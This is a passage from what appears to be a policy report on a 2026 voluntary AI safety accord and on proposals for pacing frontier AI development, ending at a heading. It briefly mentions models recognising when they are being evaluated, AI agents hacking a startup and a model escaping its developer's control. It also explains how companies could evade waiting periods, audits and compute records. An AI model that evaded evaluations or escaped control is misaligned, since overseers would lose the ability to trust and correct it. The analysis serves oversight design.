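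| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

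These dates are an improvement on a promise with no date, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would also be informative. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report, which said that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called it nonbinding.

The deadlines cover setting up the checks but not their results. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no published deadline for finishing an audit. A board committee that meets in January to review compliance may have only a few weeks of an auditor's work to consider, and perhaps none. It may also meet before the minimum standards are in place, because the meeting and the standards are due by the same day. The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after that, so it will probably have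 to reach its conclusions before any auditor has completed a serious assessment.

The phrase "minimum internal standards" is also ambiguous. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described the companies as establishing minimum standards for AI oversight, which sounds like one rule for the whole industry. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own. If so, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, much as the Seoul signatories each set their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

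OpenAI had signed with its four outside evaluators more than two weeks before the December meeting. It may not need to hire anyone else if these evaluators will examine its controls and monitoring, as the accord requires, rather than mainly the models themselves.

The officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, and repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The accord had provided for meetings about safety standards, but the signatories and the government used this meeting to discuss a security problem that affects everybody. Such discussions require no enforcement and may be one of the accord's more useful functions.

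### The case for a common floor and the case against self-policing

Supporters value the accord because it applies the same four checks to all the leading American developers. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. He also told reporters that it was a start, not the only thing the companies would do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes work on making models safer.

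The outside audit is the strongest part of this case. Developers still do much of their own safety testing, and their staff may have reasons to interpret doubtful results favorably. An outsider who sees the same evidence has less reason to do so. The auditor is only partly independent, since the company hires and presumably pays them. But an auditor with a reputation to protect is still better than none, especially one who reports to independent directors.

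The common minimum standard is a weaker argument for now, because all six companies have agreed to have controls but haven't agreed on how good those controls must be. Until their meetings produce a shared standard, even a company with lax controls can claim to comply.

Critics object mainly that nobody can make the companies keep their word. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expects incidents like the summer's hacks to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. AP also points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

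Trump responded to the enforcement problem by saying the country would "automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. Those agencies can investigate crimes, including some kinds of hacking, but skipping a voluntary audit is not a crime. Critics may also doubt how hard this White House would press the companies. The Straits Times notes that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, received some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The donations do not show that anyone softened the accord in return, but an enforcer with no financial ties to the signatories would be more convincing.

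The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that voluntary promises have some value, since the four frontier developers that signed both White House texts all scored well above average in Wang and colleagues' study. xAI has no such record, and it revised its safety framework without giving the explanations it had promised at Seoul.

The accord may be harder to check than the 2023 commitments were. Its four layers mostly operate inside the company, and the quoted passages say that auditors report to the board but do not mention publication. A researcher repeating the scoring in 2028 could confirm that a company had an auditor without learning what the auditor had found. Publishing even a short summary of each audit would answer much of the critics' case and do the companies little harm beyond some embarrassment. Writing the commitments into law would answer more of it, and the accord could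 help bring that about, as the Seoul frameworks probably did in California.

### Whether competition changed

There is little sign that the companies competed less after signing. Google made all four of its Gemini 4 releases within two months of the accord. The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. In early November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in 2025, although its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. However, Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

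None of this isolates the accord's effect. The comparison with last year is a poor test because the accord was only 37 days old when the report appeared on 5 November, so most of the acceleration must have come earlier. Faster development work also doesn't necessarily make models improve at the same rate. If AI tools let Anthropic's engineers do twice as much work, its models need not improve twice as fast, because computing power and good ideas may still be scarce.

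Releases are also a delayed signal. A model released in October has usually been in preparation for months, so Google's autumn releases mostly reflect decisions it made before the lunch. Evidence of restraint calls for the same caution. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing, so the halt cannot be credited to the accord.

A researcher would also struggle to find a comparison group. All five American frontier developers signed, so none of them can show what would have happened without the accord. Chinese developers did not sign, but they have different regulators and different access to chips, so a gap between the two groups could have many causes besides the accord. Several other things changed in the same weeks, including the companies' own pauses, which could slow development, and the growing use of AI in AI research, which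 could speed it up.

The accord gave the signatories no reason to slow down, since they had not promised to and their first deadline was still weeks away. The autumn's releases are therefore not evidence that anyone broke it. A clearer test will be possible in 2027 if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model and the company has to choose between repairing it and keeping its release date. If the company delays, the accord will have slowed one developer, while the other four can use the time to catch up.

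## What an agreement to slow development would require and how it would be checked

An agreement to slow development would make the other four developers wait as well. Its drafters would have to define what the signatories must hold back and until when, and give someone the means to check whether they complied. Researchers, state legislators and the companies themselves have made proposals since 2023, but none sets a minimum number of participants.

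### The proposals from 2023 to November 2026

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which one failed test would stop work at several companies. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and similar models, keep them off the market, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume only after an investigation and new precautions, and only if the models met safety thresholds.

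The scheme has four versions. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. In the third, they all use the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another model must be to come under the pause. The similarity question could decide whether the scheme works, because if Google's model failed and OpenAI could judge for itself that its own was different, OpenAI could carry on.

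The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, an employees' statement on tools for pacing, does not propose a particular limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, which a drafter could use. The group earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be good to start domestically.

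On 3 September 2026, five state legislators asked AI companies to jointly negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and make it independently verifiable. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) left all the terms to the negotiators. The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The New York Assembly hosts the statement on its website but did not adopt it.

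Nine days later, Amodei published his first essay, which proposed embedded evaluators, then limits on the "rate of unchecked AI progress" in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. His second essay, of 30 November, outlines a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its main limits on pace. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen that wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those thresholds should be.

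In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. They would raise the limits as safety techniques improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would mainly be *monitorability*, whether people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

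| Proposal | Who would take part | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Several frontier developers, ideally all | Nothing in three versions; require tests and pauses in the fourth |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | An international effort, with no list of companies | Support the development of tools |
| Bores and colleagues | All frontier developers | Nothing within the framework, though separate laws would still be needed |
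| Amodei | Every frontier developer under the law | Set thresholds, extend waits and block models |
| OpenAI | Every frontier developer | Not stated |

An agreement can invite every frontier developer without requiring all of them to join before it takes effect. If four of the five American developers accepted OpenAI's limits and the fifth refused, the statement does not specify whether the four should start anyway. Amodei avoids this problem domestically by asking for a statute, which a company cannot decline. He argues that a single noncompliant company could endanger the public, so in effect he requires every frontier developer to participate.

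### What an agreement could limit

*Training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to count because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That threshold only determines which companies the rules would cover and does not slow their development.

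A cap on compute would slow AI developers, but it would weaken as engineers learned to get more out of each calculation. Anthropic says it wants to replace its own compute threshold with one based on capability because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. The cap would therefore have to fall repeatedly, and each reduction would need a new negotiation.

Capability thresholds are closer to what people are worried about than compute caps are, and Amodei prefers them. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which stage of progress. A company can promise to stop when a test shows a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot reliably promise never to train such a model. The tests may also become less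 trustworthy if, as Pachocki expects, models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

Checking a waiting period requires only a calendar once everyone agrees that it has begun. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A waiting period does not limit how capable the next model may be, so on its own it could space out very large jumps in capability without making any of them smaller.

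### Perplexity and the difficulty of comparing it

OpenAI's proposed measure, *perplexity*, shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers run the model on text that they kept out of its training. They take the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N tokens:

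log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce "groundbreaking results" in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

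OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools used to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not settle on the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

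Two companies' perplexity figures are comparable only if both companies test on the same text. OpenAI reports perplexity on its internal code, which its rivals do not normally have. Developers also train on different mixtures of data, so a company that uses more code will tend to predict code better, even if its model is not better overall.

The reported figure also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, it reports 0.80. If the other splits it into 125, it reports 0.64, which would put it well past Pachocki's next window. Dividing the total by the size of the text in bytes would remove this difference. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's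 AI work, has suggested reporting such a measure.

Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's text, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because OpenAI gave permission and both companies split text in the same way. Companies now boast about low perplexity, but a company approaching a perplexity limit would want a high figure, and could get one by choosing a test text that its model predicts badly. An outside body would therefore have to choose the text and run the test.

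A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the initial stage of learning from a large body of text. thezvi points out that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 is little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

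Pachocki acknowledges this gap and notes that perplexity cannot fall to its theoretical minimum because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach the lowest perplexity they can reach, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in ability, so successive limits would have to be closer together. Perplexity is more useful as a warning sign than as the only limit. A sudden drop at OpenAI or Google would be a reason to look more closely, even if nobody can compare the two companies' figures.

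### One cycle of the waiting period

Suppose a developer finishes training a much more capable model on 1 March and the law requires a 90-day wait. Until 30 May, the company may not use the model to advance its next frontier models. Its researchers continue with the previous model, while its safety staff may use the new one for security, alignment and monitoring work. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. On 30 May, unless the agency extends the wait, the company can start using the model for general research, including building its successor.

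A 90-day wait sets the developer back by less than 90 days, because its work on the successor continues during the wait. Let W be the length of the wait and s the speed of research with the new model compared with the old. During the wait, researchers using the old model complete what would have taken W/s days with the new one, so the developer loses W × (1 − 1/s) days. With a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times faster.

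The rule would therefore set a company back only a little while AI makes a modest difference to research, and much more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger. This fits Amodei's aim of stopping self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him. The calculation leaves out other bottlenecks. If the company is short of chips rather than ideas, the wait sets it back less.

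A signatory could evade a waiting period that starts only when it declares training complete. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so the company's researchers could use late copies for weeks before the declaration. A better rule would start the waiting period when any copy first outperforms the previous model by a set margin, and would forbid its use in research from that moment.

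A company could also exploit the words "much more capable" by replacing one large improvement with several smaller ones that each fall below the threshold for a wait. To prevent this, an examiner would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety is the hardest part to police. Amodei wants it to be narrow, but the same work can both improve safety and speed up development. An engineer might in good faith ask the new model to repair the software that monitors training runs, and the repaired software might also make the next run faster. A company could also train a smaller model on the new model's answers and give the smaller one to its researchers. That would defeat the purpose of the wait even if the company never used the new model itself in research. A rule would need to cover a model's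 outputs, whether its owner uses them or a rival that rents the model does.

### What evaluators, audits and compute records can miss

*Compute records* are logs of which chips ran which job and for how long. They would help enforce a cap on training, since a very large run leaves a long record and a large electricity bill. They are weaker evidence that a company is observing a waiting period. A log can show that the new model ran for 10,000 hours in April without showing whether it was testing safeguards or designing its successor. A company could also leave chips it rented elsewhere out of the record, and an inspector who looked only at the company's own data centers would miss them.

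Auditors can connect those records to documents and interviews. But an auditor who visits once a year may arrive long after a 90-day wait has ended, and will often start with material the company selected. thezvi worries that a company could game the kind of risk report Amodei wants the law to require. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. A document written for a regulator can thus differ from the one that guides a company's decisions, though this does not show that Anthropic broke either framework.

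Embedded evaluators have the best chance of discovering what employees used a model for. They could attend planning meetings, read experiment logs and ask an engineer why a safety project needed a faster training method. Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

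A team of six outside evaluators, like Apollo's at OpenAI, cannot follow every experiment at a large company, especially with access to only some of its internal resources. thezvi argues that even well-meaning developers have valuable secrets to protect, which makes it burdensome and awkward to give evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator who depends on a company for continued access may also hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

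A further problem is that rivals cannot see the evidence. For example, Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company withheld much of the evidence behind METR's findings for commercial reasons, as Diario TI reports from TechCrunch. OpenAI could read the conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but could not check all of the evidence for it.

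Every signatory could accept the same evaluator, who would tell the others whether each company had complied without revealing how its models work. Alaga and Schuett suggest a mutual auditor for a similar purpose. Its contract with each company would let it warn all its clients when one client's model failed a test. They also suggest letting employees report violations in confidence to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. This could catch the violations that an evaluator is least likely to see, such as a manager telling a team to label ordinary research as safety work.

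### After a breach or a withdrawal

Breaking a voluntary pause carries no penalty unless the participants create one. In the loosest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, compliance depends on goodwill and public pressure. Companies that sign a binding contract may be liable for breaking it, but a rival would struggle to prove how much it lost when another company used a model 30 days early. The contract could avoid this problem by setting the payment in advance. OpenAI names no penalty for passing a threshold without permission.

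Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early version of a bill Anthropic drafted, in which outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

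That test would rarely catch a company that broke a waiting period. Using a new model in research on day 30 may speed up a dangerous trend, but it would be very hard to show that this use threatened 50 lives. The draft therefore deals more with emergencies than with the pace of development. The outline in Amodei's November essay goes further by letting regulators block training, release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

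An agreement on pace would need milder responses for ordinary breaches. If a company used its model on day 30 of a 90-day wait, the evaluator could tell the other signatories, the company could stop at once, and the agreement could add the missing 60 days to its next wait. The company would keep what its researchers had learned, but it would gain less from cheating. An honest mistake should carry a lighter penalty than concealment, since otherwise a company that discovered its own mistake would have a reason to hide it.

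The other signatories might prefer to respond by ending their own waits. That would remove the cheater's advantage, and the threat of it might deter cheating. But doing so would speed up development across the frontier, and the public would bear much of the risk. Ending the waits makes more sense as a response to repeated or deliberate breaches than to a disputed log entry. Companies would also need a quick way to settle disputes, because a ruling that took six months would come after two full waiting periods.

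The agreement would need rules for withdrawal, which the White House accord appears to lack. Without them, a developer could finish a model on 1 March, withdraw on 2 March and use the model to develop its successor the same day. A notice period at least as long as the required wait would prevent this, if the company's duties continued until the notice expired. The evaluators would also have to stay until then, or nobody could tell whether the company was complying.

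Stronger terms may increase the companies' legal risk. Lawfare notes that the antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how firmly it commits them. Even a long notice period only postpones the problem of a company leaving, because when the period ends, the remaining signatories have to decide whether to continue the pause without that company.

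## Why a developer that slows alone loses ground

A developer that slows alone would find it hard to continue, because it bears most of the burden while everyone shares the benefit. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single company can slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all cooperated.

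### What a developer gives up by slowing

The most immediate loss is revenue. In its prospectus, the document it prepared for investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic attributes growth in customer usage and revenue to new models. It also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

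Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of how falling behind affects a developer's revenue. Its revenue grew 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's recent standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slower growth largely to its models slipping in quality relative to its rivals', though he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. At that growth rate the company was in no danger of closing, but some of the customers it failed to win probably went to competitors.

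Investors have put in money expecting rapid growth. By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The difference has to come from customers or investors, so a company that disappoints both may be unable to pay for the chips it needs to catch up. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

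The effect on staff is less clear. Researchers may leave for a company with a better model, but some prefer a cautious employer. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to improve their chances of getting the job.

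Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safer practice is workable and market pressure leads others to copy it. He thinks it works best for the leading company, so a developer that falls behind also loses influence over industry standards. He admits that staying ahead has a drawback, because it speeds up the whole field.

When a developer slows down to make its models safer, others share the benefits. If OpenAI spends three months making a dangerous model safer, Meta's customers are safer too, and so are people who use neither company's products. Rivals also gain commercially. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway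 AI*. Each company therefore wants its rivals to be careful, and would rather they slow down than do so itself.

### A game with six developers

A simple game shows how these incentives combine. Suppose six identical developers each decide whether to slow down or race, and let k be the number that slow. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones:

- Each developer that slows reduces the risk from AI, which is worth 2 to every developer, including itself.
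- Each developer that slows pays a direct cost of 1, for things like extra testing and idle chips.
- Each developer that slows loses 1 to each developer that races, as customers and staff move across.

A developer that slows therefore receives 2k from the lower risk, pays 1, and loses 1 to each of the 6 − k racing developers. A developer that races receives the same 2k, plus 1 from each of the k developers that slow:

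Slowing: 2k − 1 − (6 − k) = 3k − 7

Racing: 2k + k = 3k

| Developers that slow (k) | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 11 | – |

Take one developer and suppose that m of the other five slow. If it races, it receives 3m. If it slows, the number slowing rises to m + 1, and it receives 3(m + 1) − 7 = 3m − 4. It therefore receives 4 more by racing, however many of the others slow.

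The developer's payoff is always 4 lower if it slows than if it races, however many of its five rivals slow. If m rivals slow, it gives up a gain of 1 from each of them and loses 1 to each of the 5 − m that race, for a total loss of 5. Slowing also directly lowers its payoff by 1, and it gains only 2 from the risk that it removes.

If all six developers reason this way, they all race and receive 0, although they would receive 11 each if they all slowed. A developer that slows alone receives −4, and two that slow together receive −1 each, both worse than the 0 they would receive if nobody slowed. If three slow, they receive 2 each, which is better than 0, but any of them could get 6 by going back to racing. Even when all six slow, a developer that goes back to racing gets 15 instead of 11. A minimum-participation clause can change the decision, because a developer can then sign without risking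 being one of only two that slow.

The dilemma in this game comes from the transfers between developers, not from the direct loss that caution brings. Without the transfers, a developer that slowed would gain 2 and lose 1, so slowing alone would be worthwhile. If the transfer to each racing developer is t instead of 1, racing is better by 5t − 1, so developers prefer to race once t exceeds 0.2. How much a developer loses by slowing alone therefore depends mainly on how quickly customers, staff and investors move to a faster rival.

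The game leaves out that real developers are unequal, which affects whose participation matters most, and that they decide repeatedly whether to slow, which lets them reward or punish each other. It also assumes that the first developer to slow reduces the risk as much as the sixth does, an assumption Anthropic disputes.

### A model of racing and disaster

Developers choose both whether to race and how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the second choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

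A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precautions, s. The team with the highest score wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another important quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions.

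The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival with safety s is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it expects to lose ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

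s = μ/(e × n)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ lower, which gives its AI at most an s − Δ chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the runner-up would gain by overtaking a leader that was any safer. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

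The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) set at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

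In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They summarise this as danger rising with knowledge, but their analysis includes an exception. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% if every team knows all capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

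An agreement's evaluator might therefore lead signatories to take fewer precautions by telling them how close their rivals are. Reporting only whether each signatory had complied would avoid that. But the model isn't enough to decide what an evaluator should report, because it doesn't include inspections, and learning that a rival is being careful might lead signatories to take more precautions.

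The model also leaves out regulators and agreements, although the authors suggest agreements as a way out of the race. It assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and sell them side by side. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, but a participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argued that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work well at all. The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

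### Policies that depend on rivals

In the model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic has since adopted a similar rule, in its February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2025 version, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

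In the version that took effect that July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the firmest promises to delay depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The company promises to delay such a model in two situations:

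- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

That leaves out cases where a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it does not promise to. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

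Anthropic's argument is about public safety as well as its own business. The company says that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the six-developer game, the first company to slow would then bring everyone a benefit of less than 2, and perhaps make things worse. This is possible, particularly if useful safety research requires the most capable models. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be right.

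A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe it as a commitment to pause. The rewrite was therefore a retreat, whether or not it was justified. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new conditions while no developer had a clear lead, none of them would have to slow first.

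OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

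These conditions are stricter than copying a careless rival, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival gives little assurance when the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk matters more, and it becomes easier to meet as rivals become more reckless. If criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model, OpenAI can argue that loosening its own safeguards adds little risk. One careless developer could therefore lead a company to lower standards it would have preferred to keep. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the provision may not survive.

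### Pauses by single companies

Both companies have nonetheless slowed some of their work without waiting for rivals. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and the company's largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause in August (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said teams could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

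During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing to check its models' behaviour and the new safeguards, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The new monitoring may cost more than the pause because it adds about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards.

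Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a rollout costs more than a short training pause, because the company has already paid to develop the model and can't yet sell it.

As part of its six-week delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei called the resulting delays "costly" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Smaller-scale work continues, and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time, though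 far from all of it (Profile, *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*).

### Whether the pauses show that restraint is affordable

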